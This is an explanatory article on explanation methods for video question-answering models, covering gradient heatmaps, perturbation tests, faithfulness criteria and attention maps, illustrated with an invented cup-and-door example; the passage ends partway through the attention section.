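# Explanation methods for video question answering: heatmaps, perturbation and scene-graph reasoning chains

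## How a video question-answering model works and what explaining it means

Video question answering (VideoQA) is the task of answering a natural-language question about a video clip. For example, a clip might show someone cooking, and the question might be what she adds to the pan after the onions. Current systems answer many such questions correctly, but their output is usually an option letter or a short phrase, which doesn't show which part of the clip the system used. Explanation methods try to provide this information. Some colour the pixels or frames that mattered, some remove pieces of the clip and record how the answer changes, and some present a series of reasoning steps leading to the answer. Any of these methods can produce a convincing account of the clip that misrepresents how the model reached its answer.

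### From clip to answer

*Video Question Answering*, a survey by Zhong, Xiao and colleagues (2022), distinguishes two forms of the task. In multiple-choice VideoQA the model picks one of several candidate answers, while in open-ended VideoQA it receives only the clip and the question. The questions range from plain facts, such as where an object is, to causes and the order of events.

Systems that answer questions about video now usually use a video language model, which is a language model that receives encoded video frames together with text and generates an answer. Molmo2, a family of models whose trained parameters (the weights) anyone can download, is a useful example because its developers document each step. As Clark, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Molmo2*, the system first samples two frames per second from the clip, up to a limit of 128 frames, or 384 in the long-context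 version. A ten-minute clip exceeds even the higher limit, so the long-context version spreads its 384 frames evenly, about one every 1.6 seconds. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) notes that no encoder can recover an event from a frame that the system never sampled. Explanations have the same limit, since they can cover only the frames the model received.

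A vision encoder then cuts each frame into small patches and turns each patch into a vector. A connector network pools each three-by-three window of patches into one vector and projects it into the format the language model accepts. The resulting visual token takes up a place in the input sequence, much as a word does. Molmo2 interleaves these tokens with timestamps written as text, adds the question and any options, and passes the whole sequence to the language model. The language model's transformer layers successively mix information between tokens, and the attention weight is the share that one token gives another in this mixing. The model then computes a probability for every possible next token, emits one, and repeats until the answer is complete. In multiple-choice VideoQA, the decisive token is normally the option letter, so its probability can serve as the model's score for that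 option.

Designs differ in ways that matter later. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a model that merges two-by-two patches and also feeds features from three depths of the vision encoder into the first three layers of the language model, so visual information enters at several points. *Kwai Keye-VL-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes one that encodes every frame as a separate image, with a timestamp in front. Others encode several frames together. *Tokenize Moments, Not Frames* (2026) gives a compact notation for the route from frames $F$ to visual tokens $Z$:

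$$Z = \Pi(E(U(F)))$$

Here $U$ cuts each group of $u$ consecutive frames into patches, $E$ is the vision encoder, and $\Pi$ is the projector. The system turns $T$ frames into $k = T/u$ grids of $b$ tokens each, or $kb$ visual tokens. With $u = 2$, an eight-frame clip yields four grids, so a score for one grid applies to two frames. Assigning a score to a single frame is also difficult in Molmo2, because its visual tokens can attend to tokens from other frames. After a few layers, the vector at frame 3's position may carry content from frame 6.

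Older VideoQA systems were classifiers. Zhong and colleagues describe the common layout, in which one network encodes the video, another encodes the question, a further module combines the two, and a final layer picks an answer from a fixed list used for the whole dataset. Such a system has one score per listed answer, so it is fairly clear what an explanation should account for. A generated answer, by contrast, may contain several tokens, and someone has to decide which token's probability to explain. However, a plain classifier outputs only its answer, with no written reasoning.

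### An invented example: the cup and the door

The clip, the model and the numbers in this example are made up. In an eight-frame clip, a woman holds a cup (frames 1–3), puts it down (frame 4) and opens a door (frames 5–6). The door then stands open (frames 7–8). The question is what she does after putting down the cup, and the right answer is that she opens the door. The table gives the probability that the model assigns to that answer as frames are removed.

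| Frames removed | Frames left | Probability of the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1–8 | 0.90 |
| 7–8 | 1–6 | 0.88 |
| 5–6 | 1–4 and 7–8 | 0.84 |
| 5–8 | 1–4 | 0.40 |
| all | none | 0.40 |

Removing frames 1–4, singly or together, never changes the probability, whatever else is present. A person would need frame 4, because the question is about what follows the cup. The model answers correctly without it, which means it does not use the word "after" and processes the question as if it were simply what the woman does.

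### Why the evidence is hard to see

Video frames repeat information. Frames 5–6 show the door opening and frames 7–8 show the result, so either pair can make up for the loss of the other. Removing the first pair lowers the score by 0.06 and removing the second lowers it by 0.02, but removing both lowers it by 0.50. Testing one pair at a time would suggest that hardly anything in the clip mattered. *Sufficient Frame Subsets for Video Understanding* (2026), which studies models that assign a clip to a class, calls frames "mutually redundant" for this reason.

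A model can sometimes answer a question about a video from a single frame. In *Revealing Single Frame Bias for Video-and-Language Learning*, Lei, Berg and Bansal (2022) trained a model on single frames and combined the results from several frames only at test time. In tests on VideoQA and text-to-video retrieval, it beat existing methods that used multiple frames in training. The researchers attributed this to a "static appearance bias" in the datasets, meaning that the look of a scene revealed the answer. *Revisiting the "Video" in Video-Language Understanding* (2022) introduced an "atemporal probe", a model that must choose one frame and answer from that frame alone, to measure how much of a video task can be solved with image-level understanding.

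*Video-Index* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a more recent audit of 115 multiple-choice VideoQA benchmarks, qualifies this. Given one frame, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash came within five points of its 32-frame score on only 8 of the 78 benchmarks that had all the frame and caption tests. The 2022 probe learned to pick a good frame, which may explain part of the difference. Frame order mattered less than the number of frames. On the 51 benchmarks with the relevant tests, models given shuffled frames kept a median 96% of their full accuracy. A model could therefore plausibly ignore the word "after" and lose little accuracy on many benchmarks.

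A model can also answer some questions from the text alone. Blind accuracy is a model's accuracy when it receives the question and the options but no video. Piercy, Chan and Dyanatkar (2026), in *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?*, measured it on six benchmarks, again with a Gemini model. On NExT-QA, whose questions concern causes and the order of events in short clips, the model scored 86.7% with the video and 40.3% without it, where guessing would score 20%. With a black screen in place of the video, it scored 42.5%. Averaged over the six benchmarks, the model kept about half of its full accuracy without video, or 29% after correcting for the points that guessing would earn. Piercy and colleagues do not claim to know why the model beats chance without video. The reason could be general knowledge, clumsy wrong options or exposure to the benchmark in training.

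Song and colleagues found that models scored significantly above chance on 78 of their 115 benchmarks when given only the answer options, without the video or even the question. Open-ended questions remove this shortcut because they offer no options. In the text-only tests of *Moment-Video* (2026), a benchmark of very brief events, six models answered between 1.31% and 11.01% of open-ended questions correctly. But an open-ended answer may still not depend on the video. In *Out of Sight, Not Out of Clues* (2026), Qwen3-VL-8B answered "guitar" to one question whether it was given the right video, a different video, a blank one or none.

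Blind accuracy is an average, so it can't show whether the model used the clip on a particular question. A model that could have guessed the answer may still have used the clip. *From Accuracy to Visual Dependence* (2026), a study of VideoQA on traffic footage, therefore also scores each question separately, subtracting the probability of the correct answer without video from its probability with video. For the cup and the door, the probability is 0.40 from the wording alone and 0.90 with the clip, so the clip adds 0.50.

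The phrase "blind gap" is used in two ways in this literature. In the traffic study it means blind accuracy minus chance, so a large value is bad because the model answers well above chance without the video. Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy (2026), in *Does the Model Use What It Cites?*, use it for the accuracy a model loses when every frame is black, so a large value is good because the model relies on the video. On the NExT-QA figures above, the first would be 20.3 points and the second 44.2.

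### What counts as a good explanation

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what determined the model's answer. Plausibility is the degree to which it looks right to a person. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argued that research on language models should distinguish the two, which many papers had not done. Their example is a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation of it. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge trusts a process that never took place, which may be worse than having no explanation. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) adds that an explanation can be plausible even when the prediction is wrong, and can make the wrong answer persuasive.

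Jacovi and Goldberg therefore argue that people cannot assess faithfulness by inspecting explanations, because if they already knew how the model reached its answer, they would not need an explanation. Comparing an explanation with human annotations fails too, because annotations record what a person would have used. Suppose that a heatmap for the cup-and-door answer highlights frames 4 to 6. Those frames show the cup going down and the door opening, so most viewers would approve of the heatmap, and an annotator would probably have marked the same frames, even though frame 4 had no effect on the answer.

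Jacovi and Goldberg also object to treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation simplifies the model, so the two will always differ on some input, and a single counter-example proves little. They would rather ask how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or for a given group of inputs.

Two narrower properties can be tested directly. Evidence is necessary if removing it changes the answer, and sufficient if keeping it alone preserves the answer. Studies of text models use graded versions, which Jacovi and Goldberg report under the names comprehensiveness (how much the output changes when the highest-ranked parts go) and sufficiency (how much it changes when only those parts stay). The invented example shows why one test is not enough:

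| Evidence | Probability when removed | Probability when kept alone |
|---|---|---|
| Frames 5–6 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| Frames 7–8 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| Frames 5–8 | 0.40 | 0.90 |

Removing frames 5–6 barely affects the model's confidence, yet those frames are nearly all the model needs when the others are removed. *Sufficient Frame Subsets* calls a set of frames sufficient if the model's confidence stays above a chosen threshold without any other frames. At a threshold of 0.80, frames 5–6 are sufficient on their own and so are frames 7–8, so "the evidence the model used" may not refer to a single stretch of video.

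The table shows probabilities, and a probability can fall a long way without changing the answer. At 0.40 the model still picks the door if no other option scores higher. Real tests also usually remove frames by blacking them out, and the black frames can themselves affect the output. Even a clean result only shows how the output depends on the input, and two models may need the same frames but process them quite differently.

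### Relevant, accurate, used

Explanations of VideoQA often cite a moment in the clip. A reader can ask whether the moment is relevant to the question, whether it contains what the explanation claims, and whether the model's answer depended on it. An explanation can easily meet some of these conditions and fail others. If an explanation of the cup-and-door answer cites frame 4 for "she puts down the cup", the moment is relevant and the claim is true, but the answer did not depend on that moment. If it cites frames 7–8 for "she opens the door", the claim is false because the door is already open by then, yet the model can answer from those frames alone with a probability of 0.84.

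Anyone who watches the clip can judge whether a cited region is relevant, and a person or an object detector can check its content. Testing whether the answer depends on that region requires an experiment on the model. Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy base their tests on this distinction, and they report a case in which the regions a model cited passed a detector check but the model's answers hardly depended on them.

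Some work deliberately combines relevance and dependence. *Causality Model for Semantic Understanding on Videos* (Li, 2023) trains VideoQA models around a "causal scene", the part of the clip whose removal should make answering fail. Changes elsewhere should not affect the answer. This is a reasonable goal, but a trained model may not meet it. Li had no human annotations of the causal scenes and judged them indirectly by answer accuracy. The cup-and-door model would pass that check on its one question because it answers correctly.

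### What each family of methods needs

A reasoning chain is a sequence of intermediate steps presented as leading to the answer. When a language model writes the steps in text, the chain is called a chain of thought. For the invented clip, it might read, "She puts the cup down in frame 4. She opens a door in frames 5–6. So she opens the door after putting down the cup." This is also a grounded chain because its steps cite time spans. The method needs only the model's output text, so it works on any model that can write such a chain. Every step in this example is true, but the first step played no part in how the model got its answer.

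Other chains come from computation over a scene graph, a description of a scene as objects (nodes) joined by relations (edges). A video scene graph also records when each relation holds, such as (woman, holds, cup) in frames 1–3, (woman, puts down, cup) in frame 4 and (woman, opens, door) in frames 5–6. A program can find the "puts down" edge, move to the woman's next action and return it, so it does use the word "after" in the question. To follow the chain, a reader needs the graph and the program as well as the answer, and has to trust whatever produced the graph from the pixels.

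Perturbation is a deliberate change to the input or to the model's internal connections, made to see how the output changes. Changing the input doesn't require access to the model's interior, only the ability to edit the clip or the text and query the model repeatedly. Pollard and Wray (2025), in *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words*, set the pixels of a frame to zero or replace a word with blank space, and measure how the scores of the option letters change. If a service returns no scores, an experimenter can still count how often the answer changes. The drawback is the number of queries, since eight frames, each kept or removed, already allow 256 versions of the clip.

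A heatmap colours the pixels or frames of a video according to their scores. The scores may be attention weights, or they may be attributions, which measure how much each part of the input contributed to a given output. Gradient methods compute how the answer's score would respond to a tiny change in each pixel or internal feature, and attention methods use the attention weights computed by the transformer layers. Both kinds of method require access to the model's parameters, as does perturbing internal connections, so researchers can apply them to Molmo2 or Qwen3-VL but not to a model available only through a company's interface.

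Sanders, Weir and Van Durme (2024), in *TV-TREES*, mention earlier video work of all these kinds, including a heatmap over a clip and its dialogue and a chain of thought based on a video scene graph. But much of the early work on heatmaps and masking explained action classifiers, which name the activity in a clip and receive no question. A heatmap for the label "opening a door" doesn't have to account for a question word such as "after", so a method that does well on these classifiers has not yet been tested on the harder part of VideoQA.

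## Heatmaps from gradients and activations

Heatmap methods start from one of the network's scores, such as the score of an answer, and work backwards to estimate how much each region of the clip contributed to it. Most of these methods come from image recognition. The early results on question answering are for still images, and most of the results on video are for action classifiers.

### Grad-CAM, step by step

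*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) introduced a widely used explanation method for image networks built from convolutional layers. These layers slide small filters over their input. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers that are high wherever the filter's pattern occurs. In a 3D convolutional network, the filters also slide over time, so each feature map has a time axis as well.

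Let $A^k_{tij}$ be the value of feature map $k$ in the last convolutional layer at time step $t$, row $i$ and column $j$. Let $y$ be the answer's score before the softmax, the step that turns scores into probabilities. The gradient $\partial y/\partial A^k_{tij}$ is the rate at which $y$ changes when that one value changes slightly. Grad-CAM averages the gradients over all $Z$ positions in the map to get a single weight for the map:

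$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_t\sum_i\sum_j \frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{tij}}$$

It then adds up the weighted maps and keeps only the positive part:

$$L_{tij} = \max\left(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k A^k_{tij}\right)$$

The image version is the same without the sum over $t$. Taking the positive part discards regions that count against the answer. The resulting heatmap is only as large as the feature maps, so the last step interpolates it to the size of the clip.

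As a small numerical example, suppose a second invented model, a 3D network, receives the cup-and-door clip. Its last layer has three feature maps, each with two locations, the woman and the doorway, and two time steps of four frames each.

| Pattern | Weight | Woman, frames 1–4 | Doorway, frames 1–4 | Woman, frames 5–8 | Doorway, frames 5–8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| person | 0.2 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
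| pushing movement | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| cup | −0.4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Weighted sum | | −0.2 | 0 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| Heatmap | | 0 | 0 | 1.4 | 0.5 |

The heatmap is plausible because its brightest patch lies on the woman in frames 5–8, which include the moment when she opens the door. But the patch would look the same whether the model recognised the relation "woman opens door" or only a person pushing something. The heatmap also doesn't show whether the model checked that the door opened after the cup was put down.

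The averaging step can remove evidence about order. Suppose a fourth feature map responds to a hand on the door handle, and the model does use the word "after". A stronger response in the second half of the clip raises the score for "she opens the door", with a gradient of 0.4. A stronger response in the first half lowers the score, with a gradient of −0.4, because "she opens the door" would be the wrong answer if she did so before putting the cup down. The average is zero, so the heatmap leaves out the only feature map that captures the order of events. Averaging over space alone, with a separate weight for each time step, would avoid this cancellation.

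Selvaraju and colleagues checked faithfulness on an image classifier by masking patches of 2,510 images and recording how much the classifier's score changed. These changes had a rank correlation of 0.254 with the Grad-CAM maps, which is weak but higher than the 0.168 for guided backpropagation, an older method that sends only positive gradients back to the pixels.

They also applied Grad-CAM to questions about images, where $y$ is the score of a chosen answer. For a question about the colour of a fire hydrant, the map for "red" covered the red lower part and the map for "yellow" covered the yellow cap. Grad-CAM can draw a map for any answer, including one the model rejects. The researchers also altered a picture of a cat and a dog until the classifier gave "airliner" a probability above 0.9999. The maps for the two animals still marked the right places, although the classifier gave both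 labels almost no probability. Selvaraju and colleagues present this as robustness, but it also means that a well-placed patch is not evidence that the model favoured that answer.

### Saliency Tubes and superpixels

*Saliency Tubes* (Stergiou, Kapidis and colleagues, 2019) makes a heatmap without gradients. It takes the weights that connect each feature map to the chosen class in the network's final layer, drops the maps whose weight falls below a threshold, adds up the rest and stretches the sum to the size of the clip. When a network averages each feature map to a single number and passes these numbers straight to the final layer, the gradient at every position of map $k$ equals the class weight divided by $Z$. The two methods then weight the maps in the same proportions and differ only in the threshold and in how they treat negative values.

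An example in *Saliency Tubes* resembles the invented clip. An action classifier trained on verbs receives a first-person kitchen video labelled "open door". The activation is high on the moving hand at first, then on the door once it swings. After the door leaves the picture, the activation stays high where the door was. Stergiou and colleagues infer that the network's response depends largely on the area of the motion and not just on the moving object. Stretching a map with few time steps over many frames could produce the same effect.

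Heatmaps from coarse feature maps have blurred edges, and pixel-level gradients are noisy, so some methods average pixel scores within superpixels, which are patches of neighbouring pixels with similar colour. *Gradient Weighted Superpixels for Interpretability in CNNs* (2019) weights superpixels this way and extends the technique to action recognition. It reports results similar to those of LIME, a slower method that hides superpixels and measures how the output changes. *Adaptive occlusion sensitivity analysis for visually explaining video recognition networks* (Uchiyama, Sogi and colleagues, 2022) describes a later version for video, SWAG-V, which averages and smooths the heatmap at the superpixel level. Averaging makes the heatmap follow the outlines of objects, but it gives every pixel in a superpixel the same score. If one superpixel covers both the woman's arm and her sleeve, the heatmap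 can't show which mattered.

### Excitation backpropagation

Instead of gradients, excitation backpropagation sends shares of credit back through the network. The chosen output starts with a share of 1, and each unit divides its share among the units that feed it. If unit $j$ receives input from unit $i$ with activation $a_i$ over a connection of weight $w_{ij}$, unit $i$ gets the fraction

$$P(i \mid j) = \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{\sum_{i':\, w_{i'j}\ge 0} a_{i'} w_{i'j}}$$

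if $w_{ij}$ is positive, and nothing otherwise. Suppose that three units with activations 2, 1 and 3 feed a unit through weights of 0.5, 1 and −1. The two positive products are both 1, so the first two units get half each. The third gets nothing, although its contribution of −3 was the largest in size. The map therefore omits evidence against the answer.

Bargal, Zunino and colleagues extended the method to recurrent networks, which process frames one after another and carry a summary forward, in *Excitation Backprop for RNNs* (2017). Their version sends the credit back through the time steps, normalises it over all frames and positions together, and continues through the image network that encoded each frame. The rule requires activations that are never negative, so they replaced one of the recurrent network's standard functions. They report similar performance, but the maps explain the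 altered network, not the original. A contrastive version removes credit that is not specific to the chosen class by making a second pass with the sign of that class's final weights reversed and subtracting the result.

Bargal and colleagues tested the maps' spatial accuracy by counting how often the hottest point fell on or near a hand-drawn box around the person performing the action. The plain maps succeeded on 61.5% of frames and the contrastive maps on 39.1%. The contrastive maps often marked the waves for surfing and the hoop for a basketball dunk. A classifier can reasonably use waves and hoops to tell these actions from others, so the lower score doesn't show that the contrastive maps are less faithful.

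The maps had mixed results in locating actions in time. The researchers joined clips of two different actions and used the maps to find one of them. When the method was given the action's length of 65 frames, the contrastive version reached an average precision of 73.5%, compared with 47.7% for the classifier's own probability over time. For actions of 11 frames, it reached only 15.5%. On longer, unedited videos, the hottest moment fell inside the action 65.1% of the time, compared with 57.3% for a moment chosen at random.

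Bargal and colleagues also explained a video captioning model, which is closer to VideoQA because it generates words. Starting from a single word in the caption, they found that the heat for "phone" fell on frames containing a phone. This model averages the features of all frames before generating the caption, so shuffling the frames would leave the caption unchanged. The heatmap still has a time axis, so a viewer could easily assume that the order of events influenced the caption.

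### Separating motion from appearance

A heatmap on a moving person could reflect the movement or just the person's look. Hiley, Taylor and colleagues (2019), in *Discriminating Spatial and Temporal Relevance in Deep Taylor Decompositions*, tried to separate the two for an action classifier. They used deep Taylor decomposition, a form of relevance propagation, which divides the output score among the units of each layer in turn until it reaches the pixels. They first computed the relevance for a 16-frame clip. They then repeated each frame until it filled a clip of its own, so that nothing moved, and computed the relevance for the same action again. The difference was their estimate for motion:

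$$R_{\text{motion}} = R_{\text{clip}} - R_{\text{frozen}}$$

For a clip of a man doing pull-ups, the original map marked most of the scene, especially edges. After the subtraction, positive relevance remained on the man's head and the core of his body, mostly at the highest and lowest points of the exercise, and the background's relevance became negative. Given only frozen frames, the classifier no longer predicted pull-ups. For the four frames shown in the paper, it predicted wall push-ups, golf swing and, twice, clean and jerk.

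That change of answer suggests that the classifier needed the movement. It also makes the subtraction less reliable, because $R_{\text{frozen}}$ explains a score for pull-ups in a clip that the model classified as something else. The researchers call their method an approximation, since the two parts do not add up to true fractions of the original relevance. Hiley, Preece and colleagues (2020) went further in *Explaining Motion Relevance for Activity Recognition in Video Deep Learning Models*, arguing that the frozen clips are unlike anything the model saw in training, so explanations of them "cannot be trusted". They also objected to the negative values and to the amount of computation, which grows with the number of frames.

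Their replacement needs no frozen clips. It computes an ordinary heatmap, measures how quickly each pixel's relevance changes over time, and keeps only places where the change exceeds a threshold, which they set at four standard deviations. In a test on 1,010 videos, the share of the relevant area that coincided with motion in the picture rose from 27.8% to 41.1% for deep Taylor decomposition and from 28.2% to 36.1% for Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM gained less, probably because its stretched maps hardly change over time.

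The test shows that more of the remaining heat lies on moving pixels, but not that the model used the movement. A classifier might recognise a ball from its appearance in each frame separately. As the ball flies across the picture, the heat moves with it, so relevance changes quickly at each pixel and the filter would keep that heat as motion, even though the classifier doesn't use motion. Neither method deals with the order of separate events, either. In the cup-and-door clip, the woman moves both when she puts the cup down and when she opens the door, and a map of relevant motion could mark both without showing which one the model treated as earlier.

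### Models that read a question

A transformer that processes words and image regions together has no convolutional feature maps in its later layers, so Grad-CAM doesn't carry over directly. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-Model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, combined the gradient with the attention weights instead. Each layer has several attention heads, which are parallel sets of attention weights. The method multiplies each weight in a head by the gradient of the answer's score with respect to that weight, keeps the positive part and averages over the heads. With $A_h$ for the weights of head $h$ and $\odot$ for element-by-element multiplication, this gives

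$$\bar{A} = \operatorname{mean}_h \max\left(0,\ \frac{\partial y}{\partial A_h} \odot A_h\right)$$

A table $R$ records how relevant each token is to each other token. At first, each token is relevant only to itself. Each layer that mixes tokens of one kind then updates the table by $R \leftarrow R + \bar{A}R$. Related rules carry relevance between words and image regions. The researchers applied the method to question answering about images.

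This method scores the question words as well as the pixels. The cup-and-door model from the beginning does not use the word "after", so a faithful map should give that word a score near zero, and a reader could see that something was wrong. A high score would be less informative, because it would show that the word affected the answer but not that the model had put the two events in the right order.

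The choice of layer also matters more in a video language model than in a convolutional network. The model computes its answer from the vector at the last position in the sequence. The last layer's outputs for the visual tokens do not affect that vector, so their gradients are exactly zero. An experimenter has to take the gradient at an earlier layer, or where the visual tokens enter the language model. Later layers are less suitable for scoring single frames, because the model has already mixed information between frames. Qwen3-VL takes in visual features at several layers, so the gradient at any one of them captures only part of those features' influence on the answer.

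### When the gradient vanishes

An explanation usually has to account for the whole contribution of a piece of evidence, which a gradient only approximates. Uchiyama and colleagues make the connection explicit. If $f(x)$ is the score for a clip $x$ and $x'$ is the same clip with a region covered, then

$$f(x) - f(x') \approx \nabla f(x)^{\top}(x - x')$$

The approximation can fail when the covered region is large, as a door that is visible for half the clip would be.

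A gradient heatmap fails badly where the score has levelled off. Suppose the evidence from the door opening (frames 5–6) has strength $a$, the evidence from the door standing open (frames 7–8) has strength $b$, and the score is $\min(1, a+b)$. When both are at full strength ($a = b = 1$), a slight change to either leaves the score at 1. Both gradients are therefore zero, and the heatmap is blank for exactly the frames that the answer depends on. The softmax can cause the same problem. With two options, the slope of the probability is $p(1-p)$, which falls from 0.25 at $p = 0.5$ to about 0.001 at $p = 0.999$. Grad-CAM avoids the softmax problem by using the score before the softmax, but it can still fail when values level off within the network.

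Integrated gradients fixes this by averaging the gradient along a path from an empty clip to the real one. Li, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Spatio-Temporal Perturbations for Video Attribution*, used a path of 50 steps that started from a black clip. In the invented case, $a$ and $b$ rise together from 0 to 1. Each has a gradient of 1 until both reach 0.5 and a gradient of 0 after that, so each averages 0.5, and the two shares add up to the full score of 1. The frames are no longer blank on the heatmap, but the equal shares don't show that either pair would have been enough alone. SmoothGrad, a related fix, averages the gradients over noisy copies of the clip.

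Li and colleagues compared these methods on a 3D action classifier. The insertion score in the table is the average probability of the correct class as pixels are restored to an empty clip, starting with those that have the highest heatmap values.

| Method | Hottest point in or near the human-drawn box, UCF101-24 | Insertion score, UCF101-24 | Insertion score, Something-Something-V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
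| Random map | not reported | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| Gradient | 31.8% | 0.61 | 0.25 |
| Integrated gradients | 40.9% | 0.70 | 0.31 |
| SmoothGrad | 42.3% | 0.73 | 0.29 |
| Excitation backpropagation | 43.0% | 0.66 | 0.45 |
| Grad-CAM | 48.3% | 0.74 | 0.54 |

Both repairs beat the plain gradient on every measure here, but the ranking depends on the test. Lin, Bao and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Frequency Modulation for Visually Explaining Video Understanding Models*, kept only the regions that each map marked and checked whether the classifier still classified the action correctly. On the same type of network, accuracy was 58.1% with Grad-CAM and only 1.0% with SmoothGrad. SmoothGrad maps consist of scattered dots, which make a clip hard to classify even if they are in the right places. Accuracy also depends on the network, and with Grad-CAM it was 11.2% on TSM, a different action classifier.

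### Two maps for sixteen frames

Grad-CAM ranked first on Something-Something-V2, a dataset in which movement defines the action. This is surprising because Grad-CAM has very poor time resolution. The classifier received 16 frames, but pooling had reduced the time axis of its last layer by a factor of eight. *Towards Visually Explaining Video Understanding Networks with Perturbation* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2020) points out that Grad-CAM and Saliency Tubes therefore produce only two different maps for the whole input. The paper leaves both methods out of its test of locating actions in time on this network.

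The system spread the 16 frames evenly over the clip, so each map covers half the clip, whatever its length. In a 20-second video, a one-second event would put heat on about ten seconds. Interpolation makes the heat appear to change smoothly from frame to frame, but it adds no information. In the numerical example above, frames 5–8 share one value, so the map can't distinguish the door opening from the door standing open afterwards.

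Li and colleagues suggest that 3D networks may depend more on continuous regions of space and time than on particular frames, which would explain Grad-CAM's high score. They also observe that smooth maps do well on the insertion test because these maps restore connected pieces of video. A high score is therefore weak evidence that Grad-CAM found the right moment. Applying Grad-CAM to an earlier layer would give more time steps, but Selvaraju and colleagues found that in image networks it separated classes much less well at earlier layers. Gradients taken at the pixels keep the full time resolution but are noisy.

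### Randomising the weights

If a heatmap explains what a network learned, destroying what it learned should change the map. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) tested this on image classifiers by replacing the trained weights with random ones, one layer at a time from last to first, and redrawing the map after each step. The maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed. Those from guided backpropagation hardly changed, even though the network could no longer classify anything. They resembled the output of an edge detector, a filter that marks outlines without any training.

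Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020), in *When Explanations Lie*, extended the criticism to other methods that alter the rules of backpropagation, including deep Taylor decomposition and excitation backpropagation. They found that most of these methods produced maps that did not depend on the weights of the later layers. Their tests used images, but the criticism may also apply to the video work above. Hiley and colleagues saw heavy relevance on edges in both the original and the frozen clips, and some of it may come from the method rather than the classifier. In their 2020 study, guided backpropagation also had the highest overlap with motion, at 47.5%, without any filter for motion. Moving objects have outlines, so an edge detector might score fairly well on that test too.

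Binder and colleagues (2023), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations*, replied that the check is a poor way to rank methods. Randomising the later layers leaves the earlier ones intact, so features that were strongly active will probably still contribute strongly to the output, and even a faithful map should keep some of its shape. They also showed that uninformative maps can score well, since noise changes completely every time. There is still reason to suspect a map that stays the same after randomisation, but a change shows only that the map depends on the weights.

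An easier check for multiple-choice VideoQA is to draw a separate map for each option. Selvaraju and colleagues found that the guided backpropagation maps for "cat" and "dog" were nearly identical on the same picture. If the maps for "she opens the door" and "she sits down" are just as similar, they may show where the woman is, but they don't explain why the model chose one answer over the other.

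## Attention weights, and what happens when attention is blocked

A transformer computes attention weights whenever it answers a question, so an experimenter can draw a heatmap from them without calculating gradients. However, each run produces only one set of weights, so the weights connecting the model's last token to the clip are the same for the answers "she opens the door" and "she sits down". Grad-CAM can give a different map for each answer.

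### From weights to a heatmap

Each attention head turns every token's vector into a query, a key and a value. To update a token, the head compares its query with its own key and the keys of earlier tokens, then mixes their values according to how well they match. Kim, Kim and Han (2025), in *Map the Flow*, write this as

$$\operatorname{Attention}(q,k,v)=\operatorname{softmax}\left(\frac{qk^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_h}}+M\right)v$$

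where $d_h$ is the length of each query and key. The softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. The mask $M$ adds 0 to the score of a permitted connection and $-\infty$ to that of a forbidden one, which gives the forbidden connection a weight of zero. Language models normally forbid attention to later tokens. In the models that Kim and colleagues studied, the video tokens come before the question, so they can't draw on it. The weights between video tokens are therefore the same for every question about the clip, and only maps that start from the text can reflect what the user asked.

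A heatmap over frames needs one number per frame, but a model with 32 layers and 32 heads per layer has 1,024 sets of weights. The simplest solution is to average them. If $a^{(\ell,h)}_{ij}$ is the weight that text token $i$ gives visual token $j$ in head $h$ of layer $\ell$, the score of frame $t$ is

$$s_t=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{\ell,h,i}\ \sum_{j\in t} a^{(\ell,h)}_{ij}$$

where $N$ is the number of combinations of layer, head and text token. Without the inner sum, the result is a score for each patch. (For attention over a scene graph, objects take the place of patches.) Lin, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *SPOD*, average over all heads, all question tokens and a range of middle layers to estimate how relevant each frame is to the text. Other researchers use only the token from which the model predicts its answer.

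These choices can change the attention map considerably. For a clip of moving shapes, Kim and colleagues found that the word "begins" attended to a blue sphere at the start, while "ends" attended to the sphere and a green square at the end. Averaging over the words would merge the two maps.

Averaging over heads can mislead too. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *CIRCUITPROBE*, describe each head by $p_t$, the share of its video attention that goes to frame $t$, and compute the effective number of frames it covers:

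$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{1}{\sum_t p_t^2}$$

A head that attends to a single frame scores 1, and one that divides its attention equally between two frames scores 2. If one head attends only to frame 4 and another only to frame 5, their average map covers both frames and scores 2, which wrongly suggests that a single head compared them.

Zhang and colleagues also measure how much of a head's attention goes to the video. This matters because plotting software often rescales a map so that its highest value gets the strongest colour. If 98% of a head's attention goes to the text and 1.5% to frame 5, such a map will still show frame 5 in bright red.

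Each layer also works on tokens that earlier layers have already mixed. Suppose a token in frame 6 takes 40% of its new content from frame 5 in layer 1, and the last token gives the frame 6 token a weight of 0.5 in layer 2. A map of layer 2 shows the full 0.5 on frame 6, although 0.2 of it comes from frame 5. Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema proposed for text models in 2020, corrects for this by multiplying the weight matrices of successive layers.

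### A high weight on an empty token

An attention head's output depends on the value vectors as well as the attention weights. In the made-up example below, the third column shows how much each token would add to the answer's score if its weight were 1.

| Token | Weight | Content | Weight × content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank wall | 0.80 | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| Opening door | 0.15 | 4.0 | 0.60 |
| Cup | 0.05 | 1.0 | 0.05 |

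The score is 0.73. An attention map would be brightest on the wall, but setting the wall's content to zero would lower the score only to 0.65. Doing the same to the door would lower it to 0.13.

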